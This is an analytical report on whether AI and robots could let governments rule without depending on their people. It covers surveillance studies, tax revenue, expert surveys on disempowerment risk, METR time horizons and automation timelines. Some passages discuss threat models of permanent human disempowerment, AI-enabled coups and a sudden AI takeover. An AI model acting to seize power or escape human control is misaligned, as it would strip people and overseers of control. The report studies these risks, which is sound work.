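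Weapons that find and attack a target by themselves are much harder to build. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not been successful on the American drones she investigated. The military had adapted Maven's algorithms to recognise Chinese warships, which they sometimes did. But it struggled to install them on many different kinds of drone, suppliers delivered late, and some companies preferred their own software. The navy has developed an attack drone called Goalkeeper and an armed jet ski called Whiplash, and tested both in the war in Ukraine. Planners are more willing to use such weapons at sea than in cities because commercial ships can leave before the fighting starts, which makes an algorithm less likely to hit civilians.

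Today's military AI would be of limited use to a leader planning a coup. It is best at finding tanks, ships and buildings from far away. Holding a capital means guarding ministries, searching houses and keeping crowds off the streets without destroying the city, and the leader would still need willing soldiers or police to do that.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy*, a 2023 paper by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, examines whether AI helps a government control its people. It combines records of almost 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with media reports of more than 9,000 protests and other incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020. The combined data show when local police bought facial recognition software and what happened afterwards.

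Researchers found that police bought more facial recognition technology in the three months after unrest in their area. To test whether it worked, they used the weather, because fewer people protest in heavy rain and police don't control when it rains. Good protest weather was followed by more unrest in places that had bought little facial recognition, but the effect was smaller in places that had bought a lot. The companies that won these contracts also went on to produce more new software, including software for private customers, so repression and innovation supported each other.

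This is stronger evidence than a comparison of places with and without cameras, which would mostly show that police buy cameras where they expect trouble. But police who buy facial recognition may also add officers or censor news of protests more thoroughly, and the study counts only unrest that the media reported. The researchers acknowledge that they could not measure the technology's effect directly. Their data also predate the AI systems of the past few years.

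In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against the government's Covid restrictions despite widespread camera surveillance. Within two weeks, the government dropped most of the restrictions, although the spread of the virus and the weak economy had also made them hard to keep. Police then traced many of the protesters, partly through their phones, and questioned or detained some of them. Surveillance did not stop people from winning a concession, but it made taking part more dangerous, which may discourage future protests.

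Other governments can buy the same tools. In a second study, Beraja and his colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import facial recognition from China, especially in years of unrest at home.

These systems still need human police officers. A camera can identify a woman at a protest, but an officer has to go to her flat and arrest her. The patrol robots that Savage Minds describes in Singapore and Miami watch public places and alert human officers. But facial recognition does reduce a government's need for informants. Secret police used to depend on neighbours, caretakers and colleagues to inform on people, and any of them could choose to keep quiet.

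### Most tax revenue still comes from work

Taxes on work supply about half of tax revenue in rich countries. In the OECD's figures for 2023, personal income tax supplied about 24% of tax revenue in the average member country, social security contributions about 25%, and payroll taxes another 1%. Taxes on goods and services brought in about 31%, and company taxes about 12%.

Not all income tax falls on wages, since people also pay it on dividends and rents. On the other hand, workers pay much of the tax on goods when they spend their wages. If wages account for 85% of income tax and two thirds of the tax on goods and services, the share of revenue that depends on work is

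(0.85 × 24) + 25 + 1 + (0.67 × 31) ≈ 67%

The 85% and two thirds are assumptions, but other plausible values would also give a result well above half. Even the 12% from companies depends on people for now, because very few companies make a profit without employees.

The US federal government relies even more on individuals. In the 2024 fiscal year, it got about half of its revenue from personal income taxes and about 35% from payroll taxes, compared with about 11% from companies.

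Income tax and social security contributions have made up close to half of OECD revenue since 2000, so AI has not yet visibly changed their share. If machines replaced half of all paid work and governments did not change their taxes, the average rich country would lose about a third of its revenue. To make this up from companies alone, it would have to collect nearly four times as much from them. That might be possible, since the companies would no longer be paying those wages. But a government would have to rebuild its tax system before it could ignore its workers without losing much of its revenue.

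### How replaceable people are now, role by role

| Role | What machines do now | What people still do | How replaceable people are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | Routine forms, simple benefit decisions | Unusual cases, complaints, approval | Partly |
| Military analysts | Finding and labelling objects | Checking labels, choosing targets | Mostly for finding, partly for choosing |
| Soldiers | Watching, carrying and striking, usually with a human pilot | Flying and repairing drones, holding ground | Slightly |
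| Police | Identifying and tracking people | Searches, arrests, crowd control | Mostly for watching, hardly at all for using force |
| Judges | Drafting, finding similar cases | Deciding | Hardly at all |
| Taxpayers | Almost nothing without human workers | Work that supplies about two thirds of revenue in the average rich country | Hardly at all |

These roles are hard to replace for different reasons. Robots cannot yet do most of the physical work of soldiers and police. The obstacles to replacing judges are mainly legal and political. AI can already write a plausible ruling in a simple case, so a government that no longer cared whether people accepted the rulings could replace its judges much sooner than its infantry. Replacing taxpayers would require machines to take over a large part of the economy, which a government cannot bring about just by buying software.

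Governments have automated surveillance and the processing of people's files more than their other work. This weakens officials who might have quietly ignored a cruel instruction, but the state still depends on the people with the most leverage, those who carry its weapons or fund it. A ruler can now find his opponents with far fewer helpers than he would have needed thirty years ago, though he still needs thousands of people to act against them.

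## How likely human disempowerment is

No state has ever replaced its people with machines, so nobody can calculate the probability of disempowerment from past cases, and every published estimate is somebody's judgement. The estimates also cover different outcomes. Some cover only human extinction, others combine extinction with disempowerment, and very few concern a small group ruling everyone else.

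### What AI researchers estimate

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In the latest survey, which it ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, it asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or lower, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

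The question combines extinction and permanent disempowerment in one probability. A researcher who gives extinction 1% and disempowerment 9% will therefore give the same answer, 10%, as one who gives extinction 9% and disempowerment 1%. The word "similarly" also excludes cases in which people lose influence but could get it back. It is unclear whether a dictator with a robot army would count. He would have disempowered nearly everyone, but some researchers may have thought that the species was still in charge because he was human.

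In a part of the survey closer to power concentration, researchers rated how worrying various developments would be over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that more of them had substantial or extreme concern about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (around 70%) than about powerful AI systems with badly chosen goals (46%). These figures don't show how likely either outcome is, since people can worry a great deal about something unlikely.

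AI Impacts sent survey invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences in 2023. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of those replies. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The answers also predate the events of 2025 and 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face.

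### How much the wording matters

In 2023, AI Impacts asked different researchers different versions of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median of 5% for the general version, 10% for a version about disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and 5% for a version limited to the next hundred years. The 10% figure is odd because disasters caused by losing control of AI are only some of the disasters AI could cause, so they cannot be more likely than AI disasters overall.

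The same thing happened in 2022. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggested that the result might be due to chance, since different people answered each version of the question and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. People may also find a disaster more believable when the question names a cause.

Between 2023 and 2024, the median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so researchers probably became somewhat more worried, but not twice as worried. The median can change sharply when people answer in round numbers. If 51 out of 100 researchers answer 5% and the other 49 answer 10%, the median is 5%, but it doubles if two people move from 5% to 10%.

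Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to framing a question around extinction. The 2023 survey allows a partial check of this objection, because it also asked how good or bad very advanced AI would be for people, with good outcomes among the options. According to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes. On the questions about extinction or disempowerment, between 41.2% and 51.4% gave a chance above 10%. The framing may have raised the figures slightly, although the question about good and bad outcomes also mentioned extinction as an example.

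Most researchers who took the risk seriously were not pessimists. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68% of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

### Who answers makes a larger difference

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people at a Harvard event on the subject a slightly altered version of the general question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. Most people who go to such an event are presumably already worried.

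In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the AI safety movement gave a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34% for the chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Many of them chose their careers because they believed the risk was high, which may bias their answers. They have also spent longer on the question than most AI researchers, so they may be better informed, and the survey cannot show how much each factor affects their estimates. Surveys of AI researchers in general could be biased in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

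The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put the risk at 60–80%. Others thought it was low, and a third group declined to estimate it because too little is known. Most surveys have no good way to record a refusal to estimate, and their medians come only from people willing to give a number.

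*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median estimate of 10% from 241 models built by 33 developers. The models' estimates varied much less than researchers' estimates do. They add little evidence, because the models were trained on human writing that presumably includes news reports of the surveys of researchers.

### Experts, superforecasters and newer panels

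In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which subject experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, spent months exchanging arguments. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI this century was about 3%, which IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives as the tournament's figure. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity, the AI experts' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was about 2%.

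It is hard to say which group to trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within a year or two, so it is uncertain how well their skill carries over to events in 2090. The AI experts know the technology better but have no comparable forecasting record. Both questions also define catastrophe by the number of deaths, so they exclude a future in which machines run every government and people live to ninety with no say in anything.

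*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute's newer expert panel, bears more directly on rule by a few. Experts saw a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress was rapid. Without that condition, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected little change. These experts therefore think rapid progress would endanger democracy, but an authoritarian government can still depend on its people, as today's do.

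Some of the panel's other figures are easy to misread because they are predictions about what the panel itself will say. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that events had most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. This is not a 23% chance of rapid progress. The experts would give the same answer if they were all certain that progress would be moderately fast and that 23% of the panel would call it rapid. After criticism, the institute changed the report to make this clear.

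*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an MIT-led study, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and could revise the answer after reading other people's reasons. IDM reports that the panel gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. One was the centralisation of power, for which the estimate stayed above 10% even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions.

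The study defines a catastrophe much more broadly than the other surveys do, which helps explain why its result sounds far more alarming. A million deaths, civilisation-scale damage to democracy, or financial losses of more than $100 billion would each count, and a single very destructive hurricane can cause losses that large. A country could recover from any of these.

### Estimates from inside the companies

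In September 2026, several researchers at AI companies gave personal estimates. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The newspaper's summary gave the period as "this decade", which would leave about four years instead of ten.

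SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports two more estimates of the chance of human extinction, from interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds to a coin toss. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they are not a representative sample.

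The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described something closer to permanent disempowerment. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. "Meaningful risk" might mean a 2% chance or a 30% chance.

Estimates can also depend on how the forecaster expects people to respond. A researcher might put the risk at 70% if nobody regulates AI or slows it down, but at only 5% overall because she is nearly certain that governments will regulate it strictly. As a commenter on Hanania's essay notes, some low estimates probably assume that governments will step in, so they are no argument against stepping in.

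| Who answered | What they estimated | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | No date | Median 10% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | Median 25% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | Two more large democracies turn authoritarian, if AI progress is rapid | 2040 | About 25% |
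| Panel of 272 experts, 2025 | Catastrophic harm from centralised power, with precautions | 2030 | More than 10% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | About 2036 | More than 10% |

None of these figures is an estimate of permanent disempowerment alone. Subtracting 3% from the researchers' median of 10% would not give one either, because the two figures come from different groups of people and use different dates and definitions.

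### The missing numbers

Neither of the two main accounts of disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues' paper on gradual disempowerment and Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, gives a probability for the outcome it describes. Jedlička argues that the gradual scenarios are unlikely because they leave out resistance, but does not say how unlikely.

Davidson guesses that total disempowerment despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. This is a ratio, not an absolute probability. It would imply a 1% chance if he gave each of those two outcomes 10%, and a 0.2% chance if he gave each 2%. The guess comes from rough notes he wrote after a couple of days' work on the subject, so it is best to treat it as a summary of his objections.

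### Losing influence and losing the way back

Engineers use failure-mode analysis to list the ways a machine could break down and what would have to go wrong in each case. Sienicki and Sienicki apply a looser version of this method to AI and humanity, without estimating probabilities. They count disempowerment as permanent only if humanity loses both its influence and every realistic means of restoring it.

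Many bad situations don't meet the second requirement. Suppose software has set a country's budget for twenty years and ministers simply sign it. If the finance ministry still trains economists who could write a budget, and parliament could order them to do so, people have lost influence but could regain it. If those economists have all retired and nobody can read the accounts, the second requirement is much closer to being met.

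In Sienicki and Sienicki's four-stage sequence, people hand consequential decisions to machines, human influence erodes, the realistic means of restoring it disappear, and the loss becomes permanent. They insist that each transition needs its own evidence. Proof that ministries are buying software, for example, supports the first stage but not the third. This distinction is useful because nearly all of today's evidence on automation concerns the first stage.

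They also describe a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can do to understand, restrain and interrupt them:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is the capability of the machines at time t, and C_control is the capacity to control them. The gap between them widens whenever C_AI grows faster than C_control. But there is no common unit for the two, so the formula cannot be used to calculate a number. The gap can also widen without control failing, if the safeguards were stronger than they needed to be, and it may already be too wide even if it stays constant.

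### A worked chain of conditions

A rough calculation can show where people disagree, even if its inputs are invented. Suppose that most people permanently lose their influence over the state only if five things happen in turn. Below, two imaginary people estimate the probability of each step, assuming all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Optimist | Pessimist | Pessimist's figure ÷ optimist's |
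|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do nearly all of a state's work by 2100 | 70% | 90% | 1.3 |
| Leading states use them in place of most people | 60% | 80% | 1.3 |
| Most people lose their leverage as a result | 30% | 70% | 2.3 |
| Early attempts to restore it fail | 20% | 70% | 3.5 |
| No later attempt ever succeeds | 30% | 60% | 2.0 |

Multiplying the steps gives

Optimist: 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 ≈ 0.8%

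Pessimist: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 21%

The pessimist's result is 28 times the optimist's, although their figures for any one step differ by at most a factor of 3.5. Failed correction makes the largest difference. If the optimist accepted the pessimist's figure for that step alone, the result would rise from 0.8% to 2.6%. Accepting the pessimist's figure for capable machines would raise it only to 1%.

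This ranking depends on the inputs, which roughly follow the dispute between Davidson and Kulveit. Both assume very capable machines will arrive, but they disagree about whether people could correct the consequences. Someone who gave such machines only a 5% chance of arriving this century would put the chance of disempowerment at about 1.2%, even with the pessimist's figures for everything else, and the first step would matter most in that estimate.

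The steps also affect one another. Machines capable of replacing soldiers would be good at suppressing a revolt, so the first step makes correction more likely to fail. Rapid adoption leaves people less time to object. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the same institutions may be responsible for preventing a failure and for recovering from it, so whatever weakened the courts enough for people to lose their leverage would also make that leverage harder to win back.

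Ignoring these links can produce a very misleading answer. Suppose everything depends on whether AI progress is fast or slow, and the two are equally likely. If it is fast, each of the five steps has a 90% chance, and if it is slow, each has a 10% chance. Averaged over both cases, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying five of those gives about 3%. The correct answer is

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%

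Links can also lower the risk. If Jedlička is right that rapid automation provokes resistance, then the faster states replace people, the more likely somebody is to stop them in time. A pessimist persuaded of this might cut the chance that correction fails from 70% to 40%, which would lower the total from 21% to 12%.

Adding steps to an estimate tends to lower the result, whether or not the risk is lower, so a long list of conditions can make almost anything look improbable. The pessimist gives adoption by states an 80% chance. If asked separately about armies, ministries and the economy, the pessimist might say 80% for each, and multiplying those answers would reduce the chance of adoption to 51%. To keep the original 80%, each answer would have to be about 93%, which few people would think to say.

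The 21% is also not comparable with the researchers' 10%. It includes cases where people lose their influence to a few rulers, which the survey may exclude, as well as cases where they lose it to machines. To get the chance that everybody loses influence, the calculation needs a sixth step, in which the rulers lose control too. If AI is aligned, using Davidson's ratio gives that step a probability of about one in eleven, which reduces the pessimist's 21% to about 2%. Someone who expected competition to strip rulers of control might put it at one in two, and get about 11%. The calculation also leaves out a sudden AI takeover, in which machines seize power before states have chosen to replace most of their people. The survey's question includes that possibility, so a researcher could accept the optimist's 0.8% and still reasonably answer 10%.

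## How soon it could happen

Four things would have to happen before a state could run without its people. AI would have to do the thinking that officials, analysts and commanders do now. Robots would have to do the physical work of soldiers, police and the workers who keep a country fed and supplied. Governments would have to use these machines in place of people. Finally, people would have to lose the ability to reverse the change. Most forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive cover only the first of these, so even an accurate forecast would date only the start of the process.

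### How long a task AI can finish

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates AI systems by their 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR pays professionals to do well-specified tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents and fits a curve to their successes and failures. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, so the horizon is not how long an agent can work alone.

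In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above that. The same model's 80% horizon was about 4 hours, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), an essay on the technology writer Ramez Naam's website. A simplified version of METR's curve fits both figures:

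p = H ÷ (H + t)

Here p is the chance of success, H is the 50% horizon and t is how long the task takes a person. With H at 16 hours, the chance of completing a 4-hour task is 16 ÷ 20, or 80%. On the same curve, the chance reaches 95% only for tasks of about 50 minutes or less, and 99% only for those of about 10 minutes or less. METR does not report a 99% horizon, which would take many more tasks to measure, so these last figures are extrapolations. They suggest why a system that can complete a two-day task half the time may still be unfit to run a benefits office, where a 1% error rate on a million claims would give 10,000 families the wrong payment.

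Two reanalyses of METR's time horizons found weaknesses in the measurements but not in the overall trend. The horizons have doubled about every four months in recent years. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at that doubling rate, this would shift a forecast by only about five months. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Recent models are well past this easier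 range, so it cannot explain their progress.

How soon AI could replace people depends on the kind of task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives METR's results on longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the models were weaker at tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

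Developers can train AI on coding and mathematics by letting it try millions of times and automatically checking the answers. Some government work can also be checked automatically, such as matching a tax return to bank records. But nobody can quickly check whether a criminal sentence was just or a treaty will last, so AI may take longer to learn the work of judges and diplomats than the work of clerks.

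### What happens on real work

AI companies have begun to publish how well their agents do on the companies' own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Results varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code to run finished models.

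The essay on Naam's website uses such data to argue that the famous charts are badly misleading. It estimates that the horizon on real tasks at 80% reliability is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. By its account, estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 times too high for Google and 33 times too high for OpenAI.

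A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 20 months at METR's rate. The essay's more serious claim is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. Progress looks faster in OpenAI's results on longer tasks, where success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. Both results could be true if AI is quickly getting better at sometimes doing hard tasks but only slowly getting better at always doing easy ones. A research company can benefit a great deal from an agent that succeeds half the time because its staff can discard the failures, which a police force could not do with half its arrests.

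### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has repeatedly moved its forecasts. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. AI reaches this level roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

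Their main reason was a METR investigation of Anthropic. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. Lifland and colleagues estimated AI's own contribution at 1.7 times the historical pace. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speedup by November had been under 4% even in their most aggressive model.

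Outsiders can check little of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but the essay on Naam's website cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

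OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a goal rather than a forecast, and OpenAI has commercial reasons to sound confident. *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), from Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, is slightly more cautious than the AI Futures Project, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The piece says that without any slowdown, it would be surprising, though not shocking, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

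The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, expects far slower progress. Its median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 2050, and the median superforecaster's is 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median estimate of the chance that most of the panel will agree it has arrived by then is 80%. These answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), although combining medians is only approximate. The definition of AGI is also demanding, as it requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

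Different definitions explain some of the gap between 2027 and 2050. An automated researcher needs to be good at only one occupation, while a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay AGI, as the panel defines it, by decades. But AI that could automate all white-collar work would nearly meet the panel's definition, and the AI Futures Project considers it about as likely to arrive by the end of 2027 as the panel considers AGI to arrive by 2050. The panel answered before METR's investigation of Anthropic, which might have changed some members' estimates.

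### An automated coder is not an automated state

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an automated coder as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company could reach that point before any government ministry had changed anything. Lifland and colleagues also say they do not know what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

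METR gives three reasons why an 8-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. The people METR times are like new hires who know little about the project, so an experienced employee can do far more in eight hours. The test tasks come mostly from computing, and AI's abilities vary greatly between fields. And most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. All three reasons apply to a tax inspector, who knows which local builders under-report their income, has to interview them, and may wait years for a court to decide whether she was right.

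A state would not need AI that beat every professional, though. It could do without good novelists and architects, and a dictator might accept bad judges. A government that wanted only obedient clerks and analysts could therefore have suitable AI before the 2050 forecast, but one that also needed soldiers would have to wait longer than the 2027 forecast suggests.

### Robots that can do a soldier's work

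Forethought's figures for running a humanoid robot, $18 an hour now and perhaps less than $1 with mass production, come from a 2025 analysis by the writer Benjamin Todd. A robot guarding a government gate around the clock would cost about $158,000 a year at the current rate and less than $9,000 at the lower one. The same job would take about five people, who would cost $300,000 a year at $60,000 each. A robot that could do the work would already be cheaper, so price is not the reason governments still use human guards.

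The obstacle is what robots can do. Language models learned from an enormous amount of text, but there is no comparable record of what it feels like to force a door, search a cupboard or hold a struggling man without hurting him. Self-driving cars show how long the final stage of development can take. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix in 2020. Five years later, it had only about 2,500 cars. Driving is also easier than soldiering in some ways, since roads have markings and cars are rarely attacked.

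Factories would then have to make enough robots. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025. If production doubled every year, it would pass 400,000 in 2030 and a million by 2032. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty. An established industry can double its output every year in wartime. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944. Production of simpler machines can grow faster. Ukrainian officials report that the country's drone production rose from a few thousand in 2022 to about two million in 2024. A ruler who could manage with drones and armed vehicles would therefore have a shorter wait than one who needed robots to climb stairs and search flats.

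### From a working machine to a working ministry

Governments usually take years to adopt a technology that already works. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 2025 that major weapons programmes took almost 12 years on average to deliver even a first usable version. Urgency speeds up adoption less than leaders expect. In August 2023, the Pentagon promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within two years, but by most accounts it had only hundreds by then.

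Office software can take just as long to replace. In 2019, the same auditors listed the ten old federal computer systems that most needed modernising, and agencies had finished work on three by early 2025. The US tax agency has been trying since about 2000 to replace its main record of individual taxpayers, which dates from the 1960s. AI that writes software well should shorten the programming, but much of the delay comes from contracts, budgets and the risk of interrupting payments to millions of people during the switch.

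Companies move faster, but adoption still takes years. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in August 2026. At that pace, 90% of firms would use it in about 11 years. It may take less time, because new technologies often spread slowly at first and then speed up. But a firm counts as a user even if its staff only draft emails with AI. The economist Paul David found that American factories took about four decades after the first power stations to get half their mechanical power from electric motors, partly because owners had to redesign their buildings to benefit.

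War and rivalry could speed up automation. Forethought expects competition to push armies into automating before they have adequate safeguards, and Ukraine has shown that a country fighting for survival can change its weapons within months. Even so, most peacetime evidence suggests that wholesale replacement would take a decade or more.

### Gradual and sudden displacement

Machines could displace workers gradually or all at once. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) presents an economic model of when each would happen. In the model, people and machines have two kinds of ability. Competence is skill at tasks such as coding and writing. Coordination is the ability to work with others, and it determines how large a firm can grow before it becomes inefficient.

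In one run, people and AI work in the same firm. The AI coordinates slightly less well than the best human coordinators, and its task skills slowly rise from 3 to 3.4. The number of human specialists the firm employs gradually falls from the equivalent of 4.58 to none when the AI's skill is about 3.3, so the decline would be visible in the payroll before the last specialist left.

In another run, twelve human specialists work in firms without AI, and the AI's task skills stay at 4 while its coordination improves from 0.80 to 1.04. All twelve keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85. Firms staffed only by AI then become cheaper, the human firms close, and employment falls to zero. Displacement is therefore gradual when machines replace people inside mixed firms, but when all-machine firms undercut all-human ones, it happens suddenly, without an earlier drop in employment that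 could serve as a warning.

Imas and colleagues stress that these results follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. They also think AI still coordinates badly, and cite tests in which teams of AI agents failed at 41–87% of their tasks. The model is about firms, which can go bankrupt. A ministry has no cheaper competitor, so it would probably lose its clerks gradually. An army could change faster, because a single battle against a rival could show that its human units were obsolete.

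Tax revenue could change suddenly even if ministries did not, because it depends on what happens to firms. It could also fall while everyone still had a job. In an earlier example from the same model, AI about as capable as an average person cuts the wages of the twelve specialists from 4.15 to 2.90 each and those of two coordinators from 2.41 to 1.30. All fourteen stay employed, but total wages fall from 54.6 to 37.4, so a flat tax on wages would raise nearly a third less. A government could therefore come to depend less on workers' taxes before it automated any of its own offices, provided it found another way to raise the money.

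### Two invented timelines

The dates below are illustrations, not forecasts. The fast timeline starts from OpenAI's target year and the slow one from the expert panel's median.

| Step | Fast timeline | Slow timeline |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do the thinking | 2028 | 2050 |
| Robots can do the physical work | 2 years later: 2030 | 10 years later: 2060 |
| States replace most people | 3 years later: 2033 | 15 years later: 2075 |

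The results are 42 years apart. The arrival of AI accounts for 22 of those years, robots for 8 and adoption for 12. Combining the 2028 date for AI with the slow lags for robots and adoption gives 2053, while combining the 2050 date with the fast lags gives 2055. People who disagree by 22 years about when AI will arrive can therefore nearly agree about when a state could do without its people.

Both calculations assume that each step starts only after the previous one is finished. But companies are already working on robots, and governments could replace clerks while they waited for machines that could replace soldiers. If adoption began as soon as AI could do the thinking, and robots arrived in time for it to continue without a break, the dates would be 2031 and 2065. However, the fast lags are far shorter than anything in peacetime procurement. Having robots ready in two years would probably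 require AI to do most of the design work, and completing adoption in three would probably require a war or something that feels like one.

### What would move the dates

War would shorten adoption most. On the slow timeline, a conflict that cut adoption from 15 years to 5 would move the date from 2075 to 2065. A war over Taiwan could instead lengthen the fast timeline, because the island makes most of the world's advanced computer chips, and losing them might delay the AI itself by years. A shortage of young people could also speed up adoption, because an army short of recruits can buy robots without dismissing anybody. South Korea's armed forces shrank by about 20% in six years, to 450,000 in 2025, largely because there were fewer men to conscript.

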